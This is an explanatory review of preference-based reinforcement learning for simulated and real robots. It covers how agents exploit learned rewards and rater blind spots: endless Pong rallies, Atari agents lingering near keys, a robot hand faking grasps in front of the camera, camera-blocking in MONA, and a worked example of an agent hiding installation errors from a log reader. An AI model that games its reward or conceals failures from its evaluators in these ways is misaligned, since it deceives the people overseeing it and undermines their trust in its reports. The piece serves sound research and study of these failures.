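*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports another double backflip, this time from 1,032 preferences collected in 34 minutes, or about two seconds each. This was fast because the interface lets a person select and compare whole groups of behaviours instead of judging one pair at a time. With the same interface, the researchers taught a Walker to do the splits using 616 preferences collected in 40 minutes. The smaller set took longer to collect, so the number of preferences is a poor measure of the human effort involved.

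### When the researchers are also the raters

In 2017 and 2021, the researchers gave the labels for the new behaviours themselves and chose which videos to publish. In the groupwise study, the researchers also deliberately gave comparisons related to the behaviour they had in mind.

This is good evidence that the method can work. A Hopper doesn't do one backflip after another by accident, and it had no demonstration or hidden formula to learn from. Even if the video shows its best attempt, the agent still had to be able to do the backflips.

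A good video is weak evidence of how often the method works. Christiano and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made for their three new behaviours. If the procedure succeeded in only one run out of twenty, a team could still get a good video by luck on the first attempt, or by trying again until a run succeeded. Ten successes in ten runs would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any success rate below about 74 per cent.

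The researchers' labels may also have been unusually good. Someone who built the system knows that the agent improves in small steps, and can favour a half turn for a while before insisting on a full one. When contractors tried to guide Atari agents in a similar way in 2018, the agents got stuck in fruitless loops. Contractors unfamiliar with the algorithm did give useful labels in the 2017 benchmark tests, where they handled six of the eight robot tasks. One of the researchers labelled the other two, the Reacher and the Half-Cheetah, for lack of time. But those contractors worked from written criteria such as moving to the right, so the tests don't show whether they could have taught a backflip from a one-sentence description.

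In an independent test, people who had never seen the system would each read that sentence and train an agent. A different group would then judge randomly chosen stretches of every agent's behaviour without knowing which method had produced it. For a backflip, the simulator could also count full turns and upright landings. At the 2017 study's wage, ten one-hour labelling sessions would cost only about $72.

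*Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), which reused the backflip formula, compared its own method with the 2017 one and gave each 350 annotations. Having a rival team run the 2017 method removes one source of bias, but the original backflip took 900 comparisons, so a poor result with 350 would not show that the method fails with 900.

### Drone stunts

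Merk and colleagues transferred stunts learned in simulation to a real drone. Their main test was the powerloop, in which a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, repeatedly flies around a vertical circle. They wrote a reward by hand that increases with speed along the circle and decreases with drift out of the vertical plane and with jerky commands.

They then developed a method called Reward Ensemble under Confidence, in which disagreement between the reward networks affects the predicted preference as well as the choice of pairs for the rater. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the average total rewards that the networks give two clips, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the uncertainty in those totals, calculated from how far the networks differ at each timestep. The probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is

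$$P[1 \succ 2] = \Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $x$. Take two clips with totals of 2.0 and 0.5, to which the Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.82. If the uncertainty is 1 for each clip, the new formula gives 0.86. If it is 3, the probability falls to 0.64, because the networks agree too little to support a confident prediction.

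The method also gives the agent a random bonus that tends to be larger where the networks disagree, which encourages it to fly into situations the labels haven't settled. Before each round of fitting, the method tests every network on the newest labels and restarts the worst one from scratch, to keep the networks from all drifting towards the same answer.

Merk and colleagues measured the improvement using 1,000 synthetic labels from their hand-written reward, and averaged the scores over three runs. An agent trained directly on that reward scored 432. The new method scored 382 (88.4 per cent of that), and an older preference method scored 239 (55.2 per cent).

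The gap is large, but scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 81 for the new method and 157 for the old. Agents often got no further than the first half-flip, and the researchers could not show statistical significance across all conditions. The results for the separate parts are also inconsistent. Adding the bonus to the new preference formula cut the drone's score from 281 to 154, and restarting the worst network then raised it to 382. On a simulated walking task, the bonus helped and the restarts slightly lowered the average. The 88.4 per cent is encouraging, but three runs are too few to tell which part of the method was responsible.

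No person gave any labels in that comparison. In a separate experiment, one person watched 1,064 pairs of simulated flights and gave 1,000 usable answers. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The drone learned the powerloop, and then a vertical figure of eight for which nobody had written a reward. The team trained both policies in simulation and flew them on a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training. The real flights rule out the worry that the agent had found a flaw in the simulator's physics.

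The 60.7 per cent agreement between the hand-written reward and human judgment comes from this person's choices, leaving out ties; guessing would give 50 per cent. The same person designed the reward, so a difference in taste between two people can't explain the disagreement. The formula probably missed some of what its designer cared about, and some of the choices were probably close to arbitrary. The software picked some of the pairs because the reward models gave conflicting predictions about them, and those pairs are likely to be harder to judge than average.

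The low agreement also makes the headline result of 88.4 per cent harder to interpret, because that figure scores the drone by a formula that predicted its designer's choices little better than chance. For the flights learned from human labels, the designer judged success and also chose which saved version of each policy to fly. Merk and colleagues leave larger human studies to future work.

### Gaits that outside users rated

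In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) wanted users to be able to ask a small four-legged robot for a "happy" or "scared" walk and get it after ranking just four examples. Their study included people who were not described as the researchers.

They achieved this by doing most of the training in advance. One policy learns to follow any setting of five numbers: the robot's speed, the tilt of its body, and one number each for trotting, pacing and bounding. A user describes the walk in words, and the language model GPT-4 proposes four settings that might fit. The user watches the four walks and ranks them, which gives six pairs to compare. The software splits each pair into many shorter comparisons, on the assumption that the better walk is also better in each of its parts. It then searches for the five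 numbers that best explain the ranking, and the robot can use them without retraining.

In the first of two user studies, 11 people watched videos of walks meant to look happy, sad, scared, angry or excited. They preferred the new method's version 76 per cent of the time. They also rated how well each walk matched the emotion on a scale from 1 to 7. The new method averaged 5.5, compared with 4.4 for preference learning that started from random candidates and 4.3 for GPT-4 alone. In the second study, five people each described two walks of their own choosing, such as "playful" or "nervous", ranked the candidates and rated the final result. The new method again scored 5.5, and ordinary preference learning scored 4.0.

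The two studies test different things. A person who asked for a playful walk and ranked the candidates is the right judge of whether the robot did what they wanted, but might see playfulness that a stranger would miss. The 11 viewers in the first study were closer to strangers, and they also preferred the new method's walks. With so few people, the agreement between the two groups matters more than the exact scores.

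However, the researchers had already written rewards for speed, tilt and each gait, so the users could only choose from a fixed set of behaviours. Ranking four walks could not have produced a backflip. Clark and colleagues needed four examples where others needed hundreds of comparisons, largely because they were looking for five numbers rather than a whole reward function. They expect the method to need more feedback if there are more numbers to find.

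Some of the newest work on simulated robots uses no human labels. In *MAPL*, language models rank a four-legged robot's behaviour on several criteria separately, on flat and uneven ground, stairs and obstacle courses. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tries to learn one reward that represents users who want different things. In its tests on the Hopper, the Walker and the Half-Cheetah, programs simulated the users. Those tests can show whether the method handles disagreements that the researchers programmed in, but not how much real people would disagree about what makes a good backflip.

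## Strategies that exploit errors in the learned reward

The reward model can be wrong even when every label is correct, because the labels cover only behaviour that the agent has already shown, and the model has to extrapolate beyond it. Some of its estimates will be too high and others too low, and these errors don't cancel out because training pushes the agent towards whatever gets the most reward. The agent soon drops a movement whose reward the model underestimates, but repeats and refines one whose reward it overestimates. The largest overestimates are often for behaviour unlike that in the labelled clips, where no label has corrected them.

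### Endless rallies in Pong

In Pong, a table-tennis game, a player wins a point when the opponent misses the ball. In one 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training. Some of the agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that endlessly repeated the same sequence of events.

Christiano and colleagues explain that a reward fitted only to early clips captures just part of the goal. A beginner at Pong misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad but very little that winning one is good.

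Suppose the learned reward correctly counts each lost point as −1 but wrongly counts each won point as 0. The table compares two ways of playing for a minute.

| One minute of play | True score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Win six points, lose two | +4 | −2 |
| Keep one rally going | 0 | 0 |

The agent will choose the rally. The learned reward is right about the rally itself, and the mistake is that it undervalues the alternative.

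A few labels on later play could correct this. The model gives a rally and a winning shot the same reward, so it predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either. Each time the rater chooses the winning shot, fitting raises the value of a won point. Once that value passes one third, six wins outweigh two losses and the agent does better by playing to win. An approximate reward is enough, but the agent must occasionally win a point so that the rater can see a clip of it.

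### Freezing a reward that had worked

The labels in the Pong experiment came from poor play. Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward fitted to both poor and good play would be safer. For each of their nine Atari games, they took the learned reward from the most successful run, which had received up to 6,800 labels throughout training. They froze this reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The labels were synthetic, so raters' mistakes can't explain the results.

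No new agent did significantly better in any game than the original agent had done with a changing reward. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. The predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the game score collapsed. The published curves show one run for each of these three games, so they don't show how often this failure happens.

Ibarz and colleagues trace the problem partly to badly timed rewards. They compared the learned reward with the game score over 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) and over 1,000 steps (a little over a minute), and found that the two generally agreed better over the longer period. One reason for the bad timing is that each label covers a whole clip. If a clip ends with the agent picking up a key, the network can fit the label by rewarding the moments just before the pickup.

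*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes what two of the agents did. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key, but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and rarely jumped up to catch him.

Such an error is hard to notice. Suppose a key is worth 100 points in the game, but the learned reward gives 20 for each of the five steps before the key and nothing for the key itself. An agent that walks straight to the key collects a learned reward of 100, the same as its game score. As long as agents do this, the two totals agree over a minute of play. An agent that waits beside the key for 1,000 steps collects a learned reward of 20,000 and scores nothing in the game. This waiting resembles the reward pits in the same study, but here no rater had favoured a promising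 approach.

### Features that merely go along with success

A learned reward can also depend on the wrong thing. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using the Reacher arm and two simulated care tasks, where a robot spoon-feeds a person or scratches an itch on their arm. A synthetic rater compared 52,326 pairs of whole attempts, far more than any person would label. The researchers fitted a reward to these labels, froze it and trained agents on it. The table shows how well each reward predicted the labels for new pairs, and how often the agents then succeeded.

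| Task | New pairs predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, agents trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than agents trained on the true reward, even though the latter performed the tasks better. On Reacher, the totals were 45.0 for agents trained on the learned reward and 3.4 for those trained on the true reward. The agents had therefore maximised the learned reward well, and their worse performance came from errors in that reward.

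In the feeding task, nearly all the attempts approached the person from the front. One of the network's inputs was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which changes sign as the spoon passes it. Suppose this number is 10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 when it is 10 centimetres behind. The rules "the lower the better" and "the closer to 0 the better" rank positions in the same order in front of the mouth, but in opposite orders behind it. The network had learned the first rule, so the robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

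The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the labelled attempts, joint speed correlated slightly with success, so the network gave it a small positive weight. Suppose the weight is 0.1 and the labelled attempts differ in speed by about 2. The effect on the reward is then only 0.2, which hardly changes any prediction. But an agent that spins at a speed of 100 gains 10 at every step.

When Tien and colleagues removed inputs that did not affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, performance on Reacher improved greatly. The same change did little for feeding, where the network had misused an input it needed. Leaving out a necessary input was far worse. In a separate feeding experiment, agents succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time when the reward network had all the relevant information, and 4 per cent when it had none about the food. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon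 to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward with the same limited information succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

The same could happen with any simulated robot whose raters judge by something on screen that the sensor readings leave out.

More labels helped some tasks much more than others. As the number of labelled pairs rose from 780 to 52,326, the success rate for feeding rose from 5.7 to 60.3 per cent, but the rate for itch scratching stayed close to zero. On the Half-Cheetah, whose true reward depends mostly on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 or more pairs. Simple goals seem much less prone to this failure, which makes the standard running tasks a lenient test of the method.

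### Training a new agent on a finished reward

An agent can behave well despite a badly flawed learned reward, because it may never visit the situations where the reward is wrong. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues checked for such hidden flaws by training new agents on finished rewards (*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, 2023).

One experiment on the Half-Cheetah used 2,000 synthetic labels in every run but varied how long the original agent practised while the reward was being learned, up to 8 million steps. Each setting was repeated ten times, and five new agents were trained on each finished reward. When the original agents practised longer, they ran better, but the new agents trained on the resulting rewards ran worse.

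McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happened because a well-practised agent soon produces mostly clips of good running. Few labels then cover the stages between flailing and running, which a new agent has to pass through. The reward may have guided new agents poorly without giving them anything to exploit. In the Atari experiment, by contrast, the predicted reward kept rising as the score fell, which is clear evidence of exploitation. But that experiment changed two things at once, because its new agents started from scratch and the reward was frozen.

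In a second experiment, agents earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms on a 20-by-20 grid. The original agents spent little time in the outer room, so few labels covered it, and the reward network sometimes gave high rewards there by accident. With a single reward network, some new agents did better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The averaging hardly affected the original agents, so testing only those agents would not have shown the benefit.

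These results come from synthetic labels and simple tasks, and McKinney and colleagues did not find the Half-Cheetah pattern in another small grid world. The results still show that a consistent backflip is evidence that the policy works, but not that the final learned reward is sound. A designer who needs only that policy in the same simulator can keep it and discard the reward. Someone who wants to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or a different agent should first train several new agents on it and see what they do.

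### When the search for reward gets stronger

Newer agents are better at finding high rewards, which should also make them better at finding errors in the learned reward. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tests this with a planner, which searches for good actions at each moment instead of training a policy in advance. The planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour and tries 256 variations of its next 20 actions in the simulator. The learned reward scores each variation, and the planner acts on an average that gives higher-scoring variations more weight. The researchers can make the planner optimise the learned reward more strongly by increasing the weight on the top scores, without changing the reward itself.

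On the Half-Cheetah, harder search on a reward learned from crowd workers' labels cut the true score from 480 to 262. With the true reward in place of the learned one, the same change raised the score from 884 to 980. When a robot arm had to open a drawer, the imitating policy succeeded in all ten runs, while hard search on a reward learned from 300 human labels failed in all 20.

That reward correctly predicted 97 per cent of the labels that the researchers had held back, the best result of any reward they trained. The trouble seems to have come from 55 pairs in which the rater couldn't tell the two attempts apart. When Bakshi and Bose used the true scores to order every pair, including those 55, hard search opened the drawer in six runs out of ten. When they kept only the pairs that the rater had decided, hard search never opened it, even if they put those pairs in the true order. A reward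 can predict most labels by telling good attempts from poor ones, but a planner has to choose among 256 variations of one good attempt.

Bakshi and Bose also derive how much error a search can tolerate. Let $\hat{G}$ be the gain that the learned reward predicts from choosing high-scoring plans instead of choosing at random, and $G$ the true gain. If the planner divides its choice equally among the best $k$ of $N$ plans, then

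$$|G - \hat{G}| \le \sigma \sqrt{\frac{N}{k} - 1}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the learned reward's error across the plans. Suppose the 256 predicted scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best quarter of them average about 1.3 above the mean, and the square root is 1.7, so the true gain must be positive if $\sigma$ is below about 0.7. The single best plan scores about 2.8 above the mean, but the square root is now 16, so $\sigma$ must be below about 0.18. Picking only the top plan promises roughly twice the gain and tolerates about a quarter of the error.

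Harder search did not always hurt, and on a window-opening task it helped with every number of labels. On the Hopper, it lowered the score even when the planner used the true reward, so errors in the learned reward can't explain the whole loss there. The two researchers provided the human labels for the drawer themselves, and most results are averages of ten runs. The results also come from a planner rather than a trained policy, although both search for behaviour that scores highly under the learned reward.

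### Labelling what the agent does now

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting labels while the agent trains. Once an exploit becomes common, it appears in the clips, the rater marks it down, and the reward model learns to assign it a lower reward. In the Atari study, exploits lasted only when the reward model was frozen. When feedback continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the game score while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

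Correcting an exploited error can be slow. In the runs with human raters, new labels arrived about every six hours, and the agent took another 1.2 million steps, or 22 hours of play, in between. Under the published schedule, the labelling rate also fell to about five comparisons per 100,000 steps by the end of training. At that rate, an exploit that took up one per cent of play would appear in roughly one labelled clip per million steps.

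Later studies mostly support labelling current behaviour. Bakshi and Bose gave their drawer planner 500 synthetic labels. When all 500 compared older recordings, hard search opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs. When half compared the planner's own attempts instead, it succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, and the average score rose from 504 to 834.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* learns a correction to a hand-written reward. In each round, a synthetic rater compares the newly trained agent with a reference policy. When the reward has ranked a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the value of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or beat others that learned a whole reward from preferences. Lowering values suits exploits that the reward overvalues, such as waiting beside the key,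 better than it suits the Pong example, where the reward undervalued winning.

Tien and colleagues report a contrary result. They repeatedly sampled ten attempts from the latest policy, added comparisons of them to the old data and continued training both the reward and the agent. After 50 rounds, the reward still predicted labels very well and the agent still performed badly. They call this test preliminary, and it started with a reward and a policy that had already gone wrong, which may be harder than using online labels from the start. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the success on nine Atari games will carry over to other tasks.

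### Penalising uncertainty

Another remedy is to reduce the reward wherever the model is likely to be wrong. A common way is to subtract the standard deviation of an ensemble of reward networks' outputs from their average. If three networks give a movement 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the agent receives 1. If all three give 2, it receives 2.

Bakshi and Bose tried penalising disagreement among five networks. With 500 synthetic labels, the penalty raised the drawer planner's success under hard search from 11 of 20 runs to 10 of 10. With 300 human labels, only one run in ten succeeded. The penalty didn't help on a plate-sliding task, probably because networks trained on the same labels share many of their mistakes. Their disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. In the feeding task, five networks trained only on approaches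 from the front might all give the highest reward to placing the spoon behind the head.

Ensembles of language models show a similar weakness. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. They attributed this partly to building every member from the same underlying model.

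Singha (2026) makes a much stronger claim in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. The method divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with disagreement among value networks and among simulated annotators. It reduced visits to traps by 93.6 per cent. However, that figure comes from a ten-by-ten grid with three hand-placed traps, and the annotators supplied noisy reward values instead of comparing clips. The agent's average reward was only 1.23, although reaching the goal earned a reward of 10. Unless the penalty for moving was large, the agent seems to have avoided the traps without often reaching the goal.

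Penalising an agent for straying from the labelled behaviour also discourages new behaviours, which have to stray from it. An agent held close to its first random movements could not learn a backflip. Tien and colleagues tried such a penalty with a frozen reward, using a separate network to estimate how far the agent had strayed. Performance got worse, apparently because the agent learned to exploit that network as well.

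The safest method that Bakshi and Bose tested limits how hard the planner searches. A judge ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans, and the planner searches harder only if the learned reward tends to agree with those rankings. With the true score as the judge, every run succeeded on the drawer and plate tasks, but the planner scored only 86 to 94 per cent of what the imitating policy scored without searching.

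With a human judge, the outcome depended on who ranked the 100 test pairs. The drawer opened in five of ten runs when the researcher who had labelled the training pairs ranked them, and in all ten when the other researcher did. A rater can miss mistakes that the reward model learned from that rater's own labels.

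## Strategies that exploit what the rater can see

An agent can also earn a high learned reward because raters misjudge what happened and label it wrongly, even if the reward model predicts their choices perfectly. Labelling the agent's current behaviour kept exploits from lasting in the Atari games, but it doesn't help here because raters mistakenly favour each new clip of the misleading behaviour.

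### The hand in front of the camera

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp objects, with a person judging its attempts from video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI described this as a policy that can "trick the evaluators". The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth, and reported that this addressed the problem.

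The published record consists of three sentences in a blog post and one animation. OpenAI did not report how many comparisons the raters made, how many training runs produced the false grasp, or whether the robot learned to grasp properly after the lines were added. The same animation illustrates both the false grasp and the lines, so readers can't compare the robot's behaviour before and after the change.

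Later accounts add details to the 2017 post. In the most recent, Dharna and colleagues quote the post and explain that people watched the robot from only one perspective. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) write in *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that mislead people, that the robot never touched the ball. The post doesn't mention a ball, or whether the hand touched anything.

If the reward network received the simulator's readings, as in the other robot experiments of 2017, it could have used them to distinguish a real grasp from a near miss. But the labels did not reflect that difference, so the network would have learned to reward any position that hid the gap from the camera.

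### Why a false grasp can beat a real one

Suppose that early in training the hand usually fumbles, so real attempts at a grasp look successful in 30 per cent of clips, while the false pose looks successful in 90 per cent. A rater compares one clip of each and picks the one that looks successful. If both or neither look successful, the rater guesses.

Only the false pose looks successful in 63 per cent of pairs (0.9 × 0.7). The two clips look equally good or bad in another 34 per cent, and the false pose wins half of those. It therefore wins 80 per cent of comparisons, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a reward advantage of ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.4.

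If a second camera usually showed the gap, so that the false pose looked successful in only 5 per cent of clips, the pose would win 37.5 per cent of comparisons and the real attempts would have a reward advantage of about 0.5. The order would reverse even though the robot was no better at grasping.

With one camera, practice might not solve the problem. A skilled hand whose grasps looked successful in 95 per cent of clips would be preferred to the false pose in only 52.5 per cent of comparisons. The agent might never become that skilled, because the false pose earns more reward from the start.

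*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of competition in simulated robot tasks, using AI models instead of people to score the video. In one task, a robot arm had to open the middle drawer. Training on scores from a model called Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6 points, the latter within the margin of error.

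Robometer could usually tell success from failure, but it scored the wrong drawer far above the many attempts that achieved nothing. An exploit only has to score better than the behaviour it replaces. If training keeps a policy close to where it started, the best new frequency of a behaviour $x$ is

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is its reward and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Suppose a robot hand begins with 10 per cent real grasps, 10 per cent false poses and 80 per cent fumbles, which earn 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the shares become 43, 37 and 20 per cent. A designer who tracked only real grasps would see success quadruple and might not notice that false poses had nearly done the same.

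In a second task, the arm had to stack a particular cube. Before training, Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict which of three arrangements would lead it to stack the wrong one. Training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not raise them in the other two. The wrong drawers and cubes were clearly visible, so Robometer had the information it needed and still made errors, whereas the 2017 raters lacked depth information. Human raters would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the formula depends only on the rewards, so it should apply whenever a mistaken judgment produces them.

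The fix in these experiments also resembles the white lines, because it changed the video, not the judge. The researchers redrew each video with every object not named in the instruction back in its starting position, so that opening the wrong drawer looked like doing nothing, and then had Robometer score it again. Success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer openings rose by only 1.9.

Such repairs remove only the errors someone anticipated. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) warn in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that penalising the misbehaviour people catch can reward subtler misbehaviour. With a second camera, the agent would still be rewarded for any pose that looked right from both angles.

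### Raters with a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of what training does when raters see only part of what happened. Let $G(s)$ be the true total reward of a run $s$, and $O(s)$ what the rater sees of it. After seeing a view $o$, the rater assigns probability $B(s' \mid o)$ to each run $s'$ that might have produced it. The rater then judges the run by its expected value:

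$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

If a rater sees a hand covering an object and thinks a real grasp is 90 per cent likely, they give the same value to a real grasp and a false one that looks identical. Even with unlimited labels, ordinary preference learning therefore recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, the value judged from what the rater can see, instead of the true value $G$.

Averaging $G$ over a policy's runs gives its true value, $J$, and averaging $G_{\text{obs}}$ gives its apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$. The rater overestimates some runs and underestimates others. If $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the average sizes of those errors, then

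$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the one that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the policy more than the best one, and its apparent value is higher.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the policy less than the best one, but its true value is lower. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

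They prove that if training prefers a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse, that policy must show at least one of these failures, assuming that the same events always produce the same view. This follows from the equation, because if $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and $J$ is lower, then $E^+$ must be higher or $E^-$ must be lower. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality, in which the policy's gain from evaluation errors must at least equal its loss in true value.

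In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent earns 1 point for installing a driver. It can then try to install a second package, which earns 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. It can also add a command that discards error messages, but it loses a further $r$ points if this hides a failure. If the second package doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried, and assigns some probability $p_H$ to a hidden failure.

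Suppose the installation works half the time, $r$ is 5 and $p_H$ is 0.2. A visible failure totals −4 and a hidden one totals −9, but the rater values the hidden one at 0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × 1 = −1. The averages are then as follows.

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Tries the second package and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
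| Tries the second package and hides errors | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. In general, hiding looks better than showing errors whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r$ at 5, the rater must suspect a hidden failure at least half the time to remove the advantage.

A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite failure. Suppose the package installs only 20 per cent of the time and $p_H$ is 0.8. The best plan is to install the driver and stop, which earns 1 point, but the rater takes the silent log as a sign of a hidden failure and values the plan at −7. Trying the package openly is worth −1, and the rater values it correctly, so training favours it. The agent loses 2 points by avoiding a plan that looks like a hidden failure. A robot hand trained with similarly suspicious raters might keep turning an object towards the camera when it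 should be putting it in a box.

### When the right reward can be recovered

The labels may still contain enough information to recover the true reward if the learning algorithm has a model of how the rater interprets each view. Lang and colleagues tested this with a synthetic rater in four versions of their software examples. Ordinary preference learning failed to find the best policy in all four. A method that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

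Luck played a part because different rewards can produce identical labels. In the example above, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the labels determine only the average of their values. The correct totals of 11 and 11 fit the labels, but so do totals of 1 for a success with errors shown and 21 for a success with errors discarded. An agent trained on the second pair would have a reason to discard errors, even though the algorithm had a perfect model of the rater.

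The general condition uses two matrices. $B$ turns the true totals of all possible runs into the values the rater expects from each view. $\Gamma$ turns a reward for each state into a total for each run. Unlimited labels determine the true totals, apart from an added constant, exactly when

$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}$$

The first set, $\ker B$, contains every change to the totals that averages to zero in every view, so the rater's choices can't reveal it. The second, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, contains every change that some reward function could produce. If only the zero change belongs to both, no wrong set of totals can fit the labels. Lang and colleagues also prove that, when this condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered totals.

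Finding out what raters believe is the hard part. The theory assumes that raters consider every possible run and average their values, but Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't. Li and colleagues object that beliefs specified by hand for one task don't transfer to open-ended ones. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes people who use ordinary preference learning as relying on a wrong model of the rater's beliefs and hoping it works anyway.

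In a simulator, improving the view is usually easier than modelling the rater. The software stores every object's position and can draw the scene from another angle, so choosing cameras can become a routine step. If runs of different value always looked different, and raters interpreted the views correctly, $G_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $G$.

Telling raters about a known exploit should also help. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew the policy and the simulator exactly would judge the policy's average value correctly, even from a poor view. A rater who learned that nine in ten covering poses were empty would stop approving them. But someone has to discover the exploit first, and raters can't do that if they see only the misleading angle.

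### Whether the hand deceived anyone

OpenAI's word "trick" may mean only that raters approved of a misleading pose and training made it more common. It could also imply that the agent had some model of what the raters could see and used it.

Selection by reward is enough to explain the false grasp. The agent started with random movements, some of which would have put the hand in front of the object. If the camera stayed in one place, the agent only had to learn where to put its hand relative to the object, and it could do that without any knowledge of the camera or the rater.

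*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows selection producing similar behaviour in a simple example. An agent moves boxes around a small grid and earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces an agent that earns more points by blocking the camera with a box, then pushing both boxes into the hole. In the main experiment, the agent was a table of values for positions on the grid, calculated from the rules of the game.

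Those rules include the camera, so the calculation accounts for the effect of blocking it. But the table doesn't represent an observer with beliefs. The reward was also written in code, with no human raters, so the experiment shows that this kind of behaviour doesn't require a model of a person, but it doesn't show that the 2017 agent lacked one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original release for a neural-network version, in which the agent exploited the blocked camera 91.5 per cent of the time.

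Farquhar and colleagues prevented the exploit by training the agent only on the immediate reward for each action and an overseer's approval of where that action was likely to lead. Blocking the camera then earned nothing in itself, and the neural-network agent stopped doing it. They say this method can't stop a single action that wins undeserved approval. It would therefore probably work less well against the false grasp, since raters approved of the false pose as soon as they saw it.

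Even if selection fully explains the robot hand's behaviour, there is a good case for calling it deception. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they apply the word to the hand while saying that the agent was not explicitly aware of the evaluator. On this definition, the raters' false belief matters because it explains why the behaviour lasted. A hand that blocked the view once by accident would not count, since reward would not have sustained the behaviour. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on studies of deception in animals, where signals can mislead without anyone having to establish the animal's intent.

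The objection to the word "deceive" is that most people will take it to mean more than this. Ngo and colleagues treat the false grasp as ordinary reward hacking, and reserve the term "situationally-aware reward hacking" for a policy that uses knowledge of its supervisors, for example by misbehaving only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Such knowledge is a more plausible explanation when the agent is built on a language model, which was trained on a great deal of text about how people judge things, than when the agent began by moving its joints at random.

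Moving the camera after training would help show whether the agent had only learned a rewarded position or had modelled the rater's view, since both explanations predict the same pose in the original video. In the first case, the agent would put its hand in the old place, and the new camera would show the gap. In the second, if the agent received the new camera position as input, it would move its hand to block the new line of sight.

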